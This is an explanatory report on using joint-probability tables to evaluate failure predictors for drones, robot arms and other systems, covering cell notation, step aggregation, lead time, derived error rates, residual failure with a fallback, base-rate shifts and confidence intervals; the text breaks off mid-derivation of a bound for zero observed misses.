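# Joint-probability tables for reporting how well a failure predictor works

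## The four outcomes of a failure predictor

A failure predictor, or monitor, watches another system at work and outputs 1 (an alarm) if it predicts that the system will fail and 0 (silence) if it does not. Engineers attach such predictors to robots, computing clusters and language models, usually to trigger a protective action before the failure happens. A joint-probability table reports how well a predictor works by sorting every complete trial, or run, into one of four outcomes and giving the share of all runs that ended in each. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) proposed judging forecasts by the joint distribution of what forecasters predicted and what then happened.

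In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) flew a small drone among obstacles. One neural network chose the drone's path from depth images. A second network, the failure predictor, received a new depth image 20 times a second and predicted from the latest four whether the drone would collide with something. When it raised an alarm, an emergency routine made the drone stop and land. This routine is the fallback, which is whatever the system does after an alarm. In another system, the fallback might be a call to a human supervisor.

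Each flight has one of four outcomes. In a caught failure, the predictor raises an alarm and the drone would have crashed. In a missed failure, the predictor raises no alarm and the drone crashes. In a false alarm, the predictor stops a drone that would have flown through safely. In a correct silence, it raises no alarm and the drone flies through safely. The table must record what would happen if nobody acted on the alarm. Landing the drone after an alarm prevents the crash, so a table of what actually happened would count every caught failure as a false alarm. Farid and colleagues therefore flew the stopped trials again with the predictor off.

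The notation uses two digits. The first is the prediction, the second is the truth, and 1 means failure, so p10 is the probability that a run raises an alarm and succeeds anyway. (Farid and colleagues write the same quantity with an intersection sign between the digits.) Every run lands in exactly one cell, so the four numbers sum to one. As a running example, take a drone predictor with invented figures:

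| | Drone fails (1) | Drone succeeds (0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (1) | p11 = 0.04 (caught failure) | p10 = 0.095 (false alarm) | 0.135 |
| Silence (0) | p01 = 0.01 (missed failure) | p00 = 0.855 (correct silence) | 0.865 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

The 0.05 at the foot of the failure column is the base failure rate, which depends on the drone and the rooms it flies in. The 0.135 at the end of the alarm row is the alarm rate, which depends on the predictor, and an engineer can change it by adjusting the threshold for an alarm. Powers (2015), in *Evaluation Evaluation*, makes the same distinction between prevalence, which the experimenter has to accept, and a model's bias towards positive labels, which the experimenter controls.

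### Counts, joint probabilities and conditional rates

Three kinds of table share this two-by-two shape, and papers often print one without naming it. A table of counts holds whole numbers of runs. A table of joint probabilities divides each count by the number of all runs. A table of conditional rates divides each count by only some of the runs, either those with the same true outcome or those with the same prediction. Here are the running example's four cells in each form, supposing 1,000 flights:

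| Outcome | Count | Share of all runs (joint) | Share of runs with the same true outcome | Share of runs with the same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught failure | 40 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.296 |
| Missed failure | 10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| False alarm | 95 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.704 |
| Correct silence | 855 | 0.855 | 0.90 | 0.988 |

The same ten missed failures are 1 per cent of all flights but 20 per cent of the flights that fail. Farid and colleagues' notation distinguishes the two figures by a single symbol, an intersection sign for the first, which is a joint probability, and a vertical bar for the second, which is a conditional one. Confusing the two matters less for false alarms, where the figures are 0.095 and 0.10, because most flights succeed.

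Each step from counts to rates loses information. Going from counts to joint probabilities loses the number of runs. For example, 200 flights with counts of 8, 2, 19 and 171 give exactly the same joint table as the 1,000 above, with a fifth of the evidence. Powers explains that the joint table has three degrees of freedom, because any three independent ratios fix all the others, but judging statistical significance also requires the sample size. A joint table should therefore always include the number of runs.

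Converting joint probabilities to conditional rates loses a set of totals. A predictor that catches 80 per cent of failures and raises an alarm on 10 per cent of successes could be watching a drone that crashes on 5 per cent of its flights or on 50 per cent. In the first case p11 would be 0.04 and p10 would be 0.095, while in the second they would be 0.40 and 0.05. If the totals are reported too, the joint probabilities can be recovered, because each is a total times a conditional rate. In the first case, the 0.04 is the failure rate times the share of failures caught (0.05 × 0.80), and also the alarm rate times the share of alarms that are correct (0.135 × 0.296). Murphy and Winkler worked out these two ways of factoring the joint distribution for forecasts.

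### How a run with many steps becomes one entry

The drone's predictor gives a fresh answer with every image, so a flight of a few seconds contains dozens of predictions. The table has room for one. Farid and colleagues reduce the sequence with a maximum:

run's prediction = max of ŷ(t) over all steps t < T_fail

ŷ(t) is the predictor's output at step t, and T_fail is the step at which the failure occurs. In a successful run of T steps, T_fail is set to T + 1 so every step counts. The outputs are 0 or 1, so the maximum is 1 if the predictor raises an alarm at any counted step. The run is an error if this maximum differs from the true label.

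Suppose a drone hits a pillar at step 6. If the predictor outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 in the first five steps, the flight is a caught failure, even though the output returned to 0 after the alarm. If it outputs five zeros and then a 1 at step 6, the flight is a missed failure, because an alarm counts only if it comes before the crash.

The table has one entry per flight because flights in separately drawn rooms are independent, which Farid and colleagues need for their statistical guarantees. Entering every step would yield far more data, but the steps of one flight are not independent trials, because successive images are nearly identical and what the drone sees at one moment depends on where it was the moment before.

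Taking the maximum makes a false alarm more likely the longer a run lasts. Suppose a predictor has a 0.01 chance of a false alarm at each step, and a successful run has 50 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of no false alarm during the run is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 0.61. The predictor therefore interrupts about 39 per cent of successful runs. To limit false alarms to 10 per cent of successful flights, as in the running example, the per-step chance would have to fall to about 0.002.

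Independence is a strong assumption, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the limits without it. For n steps with a false-alarm chance p at each, the chance per run lies between p and the smaller of 1 and n × p. In the case above, that is between 0.01 and 0.50. A drone's false alarms probably bunch in the same few flights, since a confusing shadow stays in view for a while, and that would put the true figure below 0.39. Per-step data that doesn't record which flight each step came from can't show how far below, so someone has to count the flights that had a false alarm.

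*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in robot experiments, where a single alarm also flags the whole run. When each decision used only one step's score, the predictor flagged most of the successful runs. Adding up the scores over a sliding window of recent steps removed many of those false alarms and delayed the alarms only slightly.

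Other rules for turning steps into a verdict can move the same run from one cell to another, so two predictors' tables are comparable only if the same rule produced both. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the alarm goes off only after the score has stayed above its threshold for a fixed number of consecutive frames, so one noisy frame can't trigger it. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) counts a failure as caught only if the alarm stays on without a break until the machine fails. That rule would count the drone with the outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 as a missed failure.

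The table also depends on what counts as a run. A drone flight has a clear beginning and end, but an AI agent may attempt one user's task several times. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten independent attempts have a 40.1 per cent chance of at least one. Gao advises using whatever unit of work an alarm creates for someone, such as a task to review. Equipment that runs without a break may have no natural unit. The equipment paper counts catches per failure and false alarms per stretch of time, so it has no unit for counting correct silences. Without their probability, p00, the results can give ratios such as the share of alarms that are right, but not a joint table.

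### Lead time

An alarm one step before the crash satisfies the maximum rule but comes too late for the drone to stop. The drone that Farid and colleagues flew takes about half a second to stop. At 20 images a second that is 10 steps, so a useful alarm has to come at least 10 steps before the crash. The lead time needed depends on the fallback, and calling a human supervisor would require much more.

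Their scoring rule accepts any alarm before the failure, even one less than 10 steps ahead. The 10 steps are used in training, where the network learns to output at each step the label that will hold 10 steps later. A table can require 10 steps of warning by taking the maximum only over steps up to T_fail − 10. If 5 of the running example's 40 caught failures had their first alarm after that step, p11 would drop from 0.04 to 0.035, and missed failures (p01) would rise by half, from 0.01 to 0.015, with the same predictor.

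Researchers who study supercomputers took a strict view of late predictions early on. A large computation saves its state from time to time, and a predicted fault is a reason to save at once. Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2013) argue in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* that a prediction is useless unless it leaves enough time to finish saving, and that a late one should count as a fault nobody predicted. That seems the right default wherever the table is meant to support a claim about safety. The required lead time then has to appear beside the table, because a slower fallback would need more warning, which would change the probabilities in the table.

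Robot arms raise a further difficulty. A crash has a moment, but an arm that drops a bowl may go on groping until time runs out, and the run officially fails only at the end. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, in its 2026 version, <br>

counts a warning at any step of a failed run as a catch and reports the time of detection separately. Under that rule, an alarm long after the bowl has hit the floor still adds to p11.

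Some evaluations therefore also estimate the failure onset, which is when things began to go wrong, and measure alarms against it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used onsets marked by a language model, so they are approximate. Among the failures that one existing detector correctly flagged, alarms came after onset on average in three of four settings, and in one of those the average delay was 27 per cent of the run's length. *ReAP* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the predictor of Römer and colleagues on one robot-control model. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) was good, but its alarms were late. Römer and colleagues point out that a predictor could score very well by waiting until the last step of every run, when a warning is too late to help.

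### Reading tables with other conventions

No standard fixes which axis holds the truth or which class comes first. The cell in the top right corner shows the trouble, taking failure as the positive class throughout:

| Source | Rows | Class listed first | Top right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Prediction | Failure | False alarm |
| Berk and colleagues | Truth | Failure | Missed failure |
| Salfner | Prediction | Success | Missed failure |
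| scikit-learn | Truth | Success | False alarm |

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) deals with predictions of failure on parole, and the margins of its table hold conditional error rates rather than totals. In *Proactive Fault Management*, Salfner (2012) lectured on predicting computer failures. The documentation for scikit-learn's *confusion_matrix*, a widely used Python function, uses the first index for the true outcome, so entry [0, 1] is a false alarm, whereas p01 in this report is a missed failure. If the running example were copied into that layout without swapping these two entries, the table would wrongly describe a drone that crashes on 13.5 per cent of flights and a predictor that misses 70 per cent of the crashes.

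The meaning of 1 varies too. Berk and colleagues call failure the "positive" and say the choice is arbitrary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 for a safe output and also 1 for an alarm, so the two digits differ when the result is correct. If the running example were coded this way, a reader who took differing digits for errors would conclude that its predictor is wrong on 89.5 per cent of runs.

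The worst confusion is in out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting inputs unlike a model's training data. A common measure is FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector recognises 95 per cent of positives. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats normal inputs as positive, so its false positives are anomalies that the detector accepted as normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines the measure the same way but links it to "false alarms", which are normal inputs flagged as anomalies. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that papers differ on which class is positive, so two figures labelled FPR@95 can be different metrics.

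Simple arithmetic is usually enough to work out how a table is laid out. Whole numbers are counts. If all four cells sum to one, the table is joint, and if each row or each column sums to one, it is conditional. In a table of counts or joint probabilities, a reader can find the truth axis by comparing the totals with the system's failure rate without the predictor, if the paper gives it. In the running example, only the failure column adds up to that rate, 0.05. To identify the positive class, a reader can ignore the words "positive" and "negative" and look for a sentence that describes one of the errors in plain terms. The cell for failures with no alarm is p01, whatever the paper calls it.

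## From the table to error rates and expected failures

The four cells are enough to work out every rate that people usually quote for a failure predictor. Each rate is either a sum of cells or a ratio of sums:

| Rate | From the cells | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Base failure rate | p11 + p01 | 0.05 |
| Alarm rate | p11 + p10 | 0.135 |
| Misclassification rate | p10 + p01 | 0.105 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | p01 / (p01 + p11) | 0.20 |
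| False positive rate (FPR) | p10 / (p10 + p00) | 0.10 |
| Precision | p11 / (p11 + p10) | 0.30 |

The misclassification rate is the share of all runs on which the predictor is wrong. The FNR is the share of failures it misses, the FPR is the share of successful runs on which it raises an alarm, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Machine-learning papers often report the complements of the first three instead. Accuracy is one minus the misclassification rate, recall (or sensitivity) is one minus the FNR, and specificity is one minus the FPR.

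### A predictor that never raises an alarm

The misclassification rate can be badly misleading when failures are rare. Suppose an engineer replaces the drone's predictor with a component that always outputs 0. This component raises no false alarms but misses every failure, so p10 falls to 0 and p01 rises to 0.05. Its misclassification rate is therefore 0.05, less than half the real predictor's 0.105.

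A predictor that never raises an alarm is wrong on p11 + p01 of runs, while a real predictor is wrong on p10 + p01. The real predictor therefore has the lower misclassification rate only if p10 is smaller than p11, that is, if more than half of its alarms are right. In the running example, only 30 per cent are. Those alarms are still informative, because the drone would crash on 30 per cent of the flights with an alarm and on only 1.2 per cent of the flights without one. *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix* (2016) requires only that a useful classifier's precision exceed the base rate. A classifier can meet that requirement and still be less accurate than one that always picks the more common class.

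*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A screening model detects 80 of the 100 and raises 495 false alarms, so its accuracy is 0.949. A rule that never predicts a positive has an accuracy of 0.990.

The cause is visible once each kind of error is written as a conditional rate times a total:

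misclassification rate = FNR × base failure rate + FPR × (1 − base failure rate)

In the running example, the misclassification rate is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.105. The weights are the shares of failures and successes among the runs, so a percentage point of FPR counts 19 times as much as a percentage point of FNR. Catching every drone crash without adding false alarms would lower the misclassification rate by only 0.01, the same improvement as lowering the FPR from 10 per cent to just under 9.

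### Uniform noise and the best possible predictor

Farid and colleagues show with a small mathematical example that more training data doesn't solve this problem. In their example, a run's true state is the sum of an observation and some noise, both drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The run fails if the sum is at least a known threshold c. The predictor receives the observation but not the noise.

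A predictor makes the fewest errors if it raises an alarm exactly when failure is more likely than success. Because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, failure is more likely when the observation is above c. If c is 1, the observation can never be above it, so this predictor never raises an alarm, even though 12.5 per cent of runs fail. (The possible pairs of observation and noise fill a square of area 4, and the pairs that sum to at least 1 fill a corner triangle of area 0.5.) Even an observation of 0.9 produces no alarm, because the chance of failure is only 45 per cent.

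Farid and colleagues' formulas give the error-minimising predictor's results for other thresholds too:

| Threshold c | Base failure rate | Misclassification rate | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |

As failures become rarer, the misclassification rate halves, but the predictor goes from missing a quarter of failures to missing all of them. Someone who saw only the misclassification column would think the predictor was improving.

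Farid and colleagues therefore replace the two shares in the identity with weights that the designer chooses:

reweighted error = (1 − λ) × FNR + λ × FPR

Setting λ to the share of runs that succeed gives the misclassification rate. The paper chooses another value because failures are important but rare, so the share of failures in the data is a poor guide to how much each kind of error matters. A network trained to minimise plain misclassification will tend to predict success, which defeats its purpose. The paper also proves upper bounds on the reweighted error.

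With equal weights (λ = 0.5), the running example's predictor scores 0.15 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, so the ranking reverses. In the noise example with c = 1, the best predictor under equal weights raises an alarm whenever the observation is above 0.25. It misses about 6 per cent of failures and raises an alarm on 29 per cent of successes. It is wrong on 27 per cent of all runs, more than twice as many as a predictor that never raises an alarm, but most engineers guarding against crashes would probably still prefer it.

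### Failures that remain with a fallback

None of these rates gives the number a safety engineer most wants, which is how often the drone will crash once the predictor and its emergency landing are in use. This residual failure rate depends on the fallback as well as on the predictor. Let a be the chance that the fallback fails on a run that would have failed anyway, for instance because the drone can't stop in time. Let b be the chance that the fallback causes a failure on a run that would have succeeded, for instance because the drone lands on a staircase. Missed failures still fail, a share a of caught failures still fail, and a share b of false alarms turn into failures. Correct silences add nothing, so:

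residual failure rate = p01 + a × p11 + b × p10

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.02, the crash rate in the running example is 0.01 + 0.004 + 0.0019 = 0.0159, so the predictor and its fallback cut it from 5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Most of the remaining crashes come from failures the predictor missed. A perfect fallback would still leave p01, so getting the crash rate below 1 per cent requires a better predictor.

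Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2022), in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, treat missed detections as the direct cause of accidents in safety-critical systems. False alarms, in their view, mostly make a system less available, though they can lead to danger indirectly. The size of b measures that indirect danger. The predictor stops helping when the failures caused by false alarms equal the failures prevented:

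b = (1 − a) × p11 / p10

For the running example, this is 0.9 × 0.04 / 0.095, or about 0.38. A drone that lands itself is unlikely to come to harm that often, so the predictor has a wide margin. The margin would be narrower for a car that brakes hard in fast traffic.

An engineer can count the 5 late catches assumed earlier as missed failures, or leave them in p11 and raise a from 0.1 to about 0.21. Either method gives a residual failure rate of 0.0204, but using both would count the same crashes twice.

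The values of a and b must also come from runs like those on which this predictor raises alarms. A landing routine that works 99 times in 100 in an empty hall may do much worse in the cluttered rooms where the predictor raises alarms. The formula also assumes that runs without an alarm go as they would have without a predictor, which may not be true if operators take more risks because they trust it. Trials of whole systems with and without a predictor can test whether the formula holds.

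### Expected cost

Crashes are not the only cost, since every alarm also interrupts a flight. If L is the loss from a failure and K is the cost of using the fallback once, then:

expected cost per run = L × residual failure rate + K × alarm rate

Without a predictor, the expected cost is L × the base failure rate. In the running example, the predictor reduces the expected cost of crashes by 0.0341 × L and adds an expected 0.135 × K for emergency landings, so it is worth having if a crash costs more than about four emergency landings. With a perfect fallback, the predictor is worth having whenever K / L is below its precision.

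Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use a similar scheme for classifiers in general. They charge for every positive prediction and for every missed positive, and then measure the excess over a perfect classifier. In the notation used here, with c now standing for K / L, the excess is:

excess cost (in units of L) = c × p10 + (1 − c) × p01

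A missed failure adds 1 − c to the excess loss, rather than 1, because a correct alarm would itself have added a loss of c. If c is one half, the excess is exactly half the misclassification rate. Ranking predictors by accuracy therefore means treating a failure as only twice as bad as responding to an alarm. Flores and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, this would mean treating erectile dysfunction caused by unnecessary treatment as half as bad as death. When they used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was still the most common metric at two of them, the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT.

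In a simulation, Baygin and colleagues applied five threshold rules to the same scores, with 10 per cent of cases positive and a missed positive costing 20 times as much as a false alarm. The more accurate a rule was, the higher its cost. The most accurate rule misclassified about 5.5 per cent of cases and cost 473.5 per 1,000 cases, while the least accurate misclassified about 18 per cent and cost 274 per 1,000.

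### Joint or conditional figures

Researchers disagree about whether to report joint probabilities at all. Critics object that a joint probability depends on both the predictor's quality and the failure rate of whichever test set its makers used. Farid and colleagues, for example, tested their drone in simulated rooms with randomly placed obstacles, where it crashed on 25.3 per cent of flights, and in rooms with extra obstacles hidden behind others, where it crashed on 51.4 per cent. They made the second set of rooms hard on purpose, so a high p11 there would partly reflect the choice of rooms.

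*Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix* describes joint probabilities as less general than conditional ones, because they depend on the base rate. Two conditional rates are enough to characterise the classifier itself. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) provides some evidence for this view. It compares metrics on data in which the base rate varies but the relationships between variables stay the same. Metrics that depend less on the base rate gave more consistent scores and ranked models more consistently. The area under the ROC curve was the most consistent. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

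The case for joint figures is that only they show how often harm occurs, since an FNR leaves out how many runs fail. Flores and colleagues want to judge classifiers by the consequences of using them, and their expected cost depends directly on the base rate. But they also assume that the base rate is the same in testing and in use, which the critics doubt.

Confusing a probability over all runs with a rate over only the runs where the predictor is needed can reverse a safety verdict. Gharib and colleagues derived an acceptable risk of 0.01 for a detector of attacks on a car's internal network. The standards they cite express such limits as a probability of failure on demand for functions that act only when needed. The running example's predictor would just meet a limit of 0.01 if the limit applied to all runs, since p01 is 0.01. It would fail the same limit if the limit applied only to runs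 where it is needed, because it misses 20 per cent of those.

Murphy and Winkler's two factorisations make clear what each kind of report leaves out. Their likelihood–base rate factorisation is:

P(prediction and truth) = P(prediction given truth) × P(truth)

A paper that prints only the FNR and FPR keeps the conditional part of this product. Readers learn how well the predictor separates failures from successes but not how often the system fails. The calibration–refinement factorisation goes the other way:

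P(prediction and truth) = P(truth given prediction) × P(prediction)

A paper that reports only the precision and the share of cases without an alarm that end in failure shows how far to trust each output, but not how often the alarm will sound. *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017) describes how solar flare forecasters use the same two factorisations.

Neither conditional part is enough on its own. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) cites Murphy and Winkler's observation that a forecast can discriminate perfectly and still be uncalibrated. In an extreme case, a perfect failure predictor with its outputs swapped would still separate failures from successes, but every prediction would be wrong.

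In weather forecasting, a practical objection to reporting the full table is its size. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, studied 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City. A full joint distribution of forecast and observed temperature changes, degree by degree, would have needed 5,328 independent numbers for each forecasting system. They cut this to 120 by grouping the changes into bins, and still found problems that an average error conceals. One computer model's forecasts were only 0.62°F too cold on average, but when it predicted a fall of about 5°F, the temperature stayed roughly the same more than half the time.

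A failure predictor's joint table needs only three numbers, so it is easy to print in full, and readers can then calculate whichever conditional rates they want. The critics are right that FNR and FPR are better for comparing predictors tested in different places. But the joint figures are essential for estimating how often people will come to harm, provided that the test runs fail about as often as the real ones will.

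### Moving the table to another base failure rate

When the test runs fail more often than the real ones will, the likelihood–base rate factorisation gives a way to adjust the table. Keep the FNR and FPR, put in the new base failure rate, and multiply out the cells again. Suppose the drone moves to easier rooms where it crashes on 0.5 per cent of flights:

| | Drone fails (1) | Drone succeeds (0) | Total |
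|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (1) | p11 = 0.004 | p10 = 0.0995 | 0.1035 |
| Silence (0) | p01 = 0.001 | p00 = 0.8955 | 0.8965 |
| Total | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1 |

Precision falls from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent, so there are about 25 false alarms for every caught failure. The misclassification rate falls only slightly, from 0.105 to 0.1005. Baygin and colleagues did the same calculation with the same FNR and FPR over a wider range of base rates. Precision fell from 0.889 when half the cases were positive to 0.008 when one in 1,000 was, while accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90.

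The effect on safety is larger than the precision suggests. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.02 as before, the residual failure rate in the easier rooms is 0.0034. The predictor now prevents about a third of crashes, down from about two thirds. It stops helping when b reaches 0.036, down from 0.38, and it is worth having only if a crash is at least as bad as 64 emergency landings, up from four. If the drone crashed on fewer than about 0.28 per cent of flights, emergency landings triggered by the same predictor, with the same FNR and FPR, would cause more crashes than they prevented.

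The recalculated table is accurate only if the FNR and FPR stay the same in the new rooms. Baygin and colleagues warn that in real data the scores of positive and negative cases rarely keep the same distributions when the base rate changes. Easier rooms might mainly eliminate the crashes that the predictor can detect, which would raise the FNR. Holding the crash rates among silent and alarm flights fixed instead would not work, because 1.2 per cent of silent flights in the original table end in a crash and the rate for alarm flights is even higher, so no mix of the two can give an overall rate of 0.5 per cent. The recalculated table is best treated as a rough forecast until someone has labelled some runs in the new setting.

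### Recovering a table from published scores

Many papers print no table, but readers can often rebuild one from the scores. Suppose a paper gives accuracy A, precision P and recall R, with failure as the positive class. Write q for the unknown base failure rate. The cells for failures are p11 = R × q and p01 = (1 − R) × q. Precision fixes the ratio of false alarms to caught failures at (1 − P) / P, so p10 = R × q × (1 − P) / P. The two error cells must add up to 1 − A, which gives:

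base failure rate = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

In the running example, accuracy (A) is 0.895, precision (P) is 0.296 and recall (R) is 0.80, so the base failure rate is 0.105 / (0.20 + 1.90) = 0.05. The table's cells can then be calculated from this rate and the scores. The formula cannot determine the base failure rate if the predictor catches no failures or is perfect, because many base failure rates are then compatible with the same scores.

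Other sets of three scores work too, if they are independent of one another. Bowes, Hall and Gray (2012) worked out how to rebuild the table for software fault predictors from many published measures. *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models* uses this method to compare 600 models from 42 studies that had reported different measures.

Rounding limits what a reader can recover, and some combinations of scores suffer much more than others. If a paper rounded the running example's accuracy, precision and recall to 0.90, 0.30 and 0.80, the base failure rate could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 5.2 per cent, which is good enough for most purposes. With specificity in place of precision, the formula is:

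base failure rate = (A − specificity) / (R − specificity)

The rounded accuracy and specificity are both 0.90, so this formula gives a base failure rate of zero. Baygin and colleagues found that an accuracy of 0.89, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 fit any base failure rate up to 20 per cent. Printing the same scores to four decimals narrows the range to 9.9–10.1 per cent. Rounding is also a problem for very accurate predictors, because an accuracy printed as 0.99 could mean an error rate anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. The recovered base failure rate would be uncertain by the same factor of three.

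The algebra can also expose mistakes. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) tests whether any table of whole numbers could have produced a paper's scores, given the rounding and the numbers of positive and negative cases. In one of Baygin and colleagues' examples, with 50 positive and 150 negative cases, a sensitivity of 0.8400 and a specificity of 0.9400 require an accuracy of 0.9150. A reported accuracy of 0.9133 is therefore impossible for a single table, although it looks plausible. The mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the experiment went wrong, because averaging scores over several test sets can also break the identities.

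Papers often report too little information to rebuild the table. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) describes an attempt to rebuild the tables behind 2,456 published results. For 823 of them, about a third, the papers had not reported enough to check whether the scores were consistent.

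## Estimating the table from labelled trials

The running example has so far used exact probabilities. For a real predictor, an engineer has to estimate the probabilities from test runs whose true outcomes are known. The estimate for each cell is the number of runs that fall in it divided by the total number of runs.

If the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions, the four counts follow a multinomial distribution, like the counts of faces from a loaded four-sided die. With n runs, of which n11 are caught failures and so on, the probability of a particular set of counts is:

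n! / (n11! × n01! × n10! × n00!) × p11^n11 × p01^n01 × p10^n10 × p00^n00

Each cell's count on its own is then binomial, so its estimated probability has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the running example's p01 of 0.01, the standard error is 0.003 with 1,000 flights and 0.007 with 200, which is about 70% of p01.

### Five tables from real robots

Farid and colleagues tested their predictors on a drone and a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. The drone made 15 flights among randomly placed obstacles and 15 among obstacles hidden behind others. The arm made 30 attempts to lift a mug with each of three control networks. These networks came from different stages of training and failed on about 12, 22 and 47 per cent of attempts in simulation. An attempt failed if the arm did not lift the mug, or if the gripper hit it with more than 20 newtons of force before grasping it.

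| Test | Runs | Caught failures | Missed failures | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 15 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Mug, best network | 30 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| Mug, middle network | 30 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Mug, worst network | 30 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

An alarm stopped the drone, so the researchers had to repeat each stopped flight to find out whether it would have crashed. This took 3 repeats in the first test and 11 in the second. The arm carried on after an alarm, and the researchers recorded whether it lifted the mug. The arm's method is more reliable because the prediction and the outcome come from the same run. A repeated flight faces the same obstacles, but a small difference in the drone's motion could turn a crash into a near miss, and a correct alarm would then be recorded as a false one.

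A third method records trials with no predictor running, then runs the predictor on the recordings. *ActProbe* (2026) logged the actions and outcomes of a real humanoid robot handling objects on a table, then checked when each detector would have raised an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* also tests its detectors on recorded runs. Because replay tests rival predictors on the same runs, luck in the choice of runs can't favour one of them. All three methods require someone to let the robot fail, which is acceptable when it might drop a pear but not when it is a car carrying passengers. Operators of deployed systems usually act on the alarm, so they don't learn whether the system would have failed without their intervention.

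The counts in a table must add up to the number of runs, and the joint probabilities to one, so adding them up catches some copying errors. In one machine-converted text of the preprint by Farid and colleagues, the caught failures for the worst mug network are 1/30, and the four cells add up to 20/30. The published conference paper has 11/30, which makes the total 30/30. The conversion probably dropped a digit, since it also scrambled one of the results tables. Checking the misclassification rate would not have revealed the error, because that rate doesn't include p11, the caught failures. Checking the base failure rate would have, because 2 failures in 30 is hard to reconcile with a network that failed on 47 per cent of attempts in simulation. Adding up the cells can't reveal that two entries have been swapped, because the total stays the same.

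### An interval for one cell

The textbook 95 per cent confidence interval for a proportion is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the estimate. For an empty cell, this gives an interval from zero to zero, which would wrongly imply that 15 flights are enough to prove that the predictor never misses a failure.

More trials do not always make the interval more reliable. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often the interval contains the true value. For an event with a probability of 0.005, which is in the range of rare missed failures, it does so 94.5 per cent of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2 per cent of the time with 592. The rate drops because, with 592 trials, the interval from a single observed event ends just below 0.005.

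The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the estimate. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed share p̂. Solving for the two limits, with z = 1.96, gives:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, works directly from binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the value of p at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. Its lower limit is the value at which a count as high or higher would have that probability. The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian relative that starts from a weak prior. For the middle mug network's 3 false alarms in 30 attempts, the four methods give:

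| Method | 95% interval for p10 |
|---|---|
| Textbook | −0.007 to 0.207 |
| Wilson | 0.035 to 0.256 |
| Exact | 0.021 to 0.265 |
| Jeffreys | 0.029 to 0.243 |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists that it contain the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, which seems reasonable for a safety claim. For very rare events, the Wilson interval can miss the true value more often. When the true probability is about 0.18/n, the interval contains it only about 84 per cent of the time in large samples. But these misses occur when one observed failure pushes the whole interval above the true rate, so they make the system look worse than it is.

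The same methods work for any rate in the table if the engineer uses the right counts. For the misclassification rate, the engineer should add the counts of the two kinds of error before calculating the interval. The middle mug network's predictor was wrong on 4 attempts in 30, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.05 to 0.30. Adding the separate upper limits for p01 and p10 would instead give an upper limit of 0.42. Even the correct interval is far too wide to test the error bounds that Farid and colleagues proved for the same predictors.

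### Reading a zero

In the 30 drone flights, the predictors missed no crash. How much that shows depends on which rate one asks about. If the true miss probability is p, the chance of no misses in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5 per cent are implausible, so the upper bound is:

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

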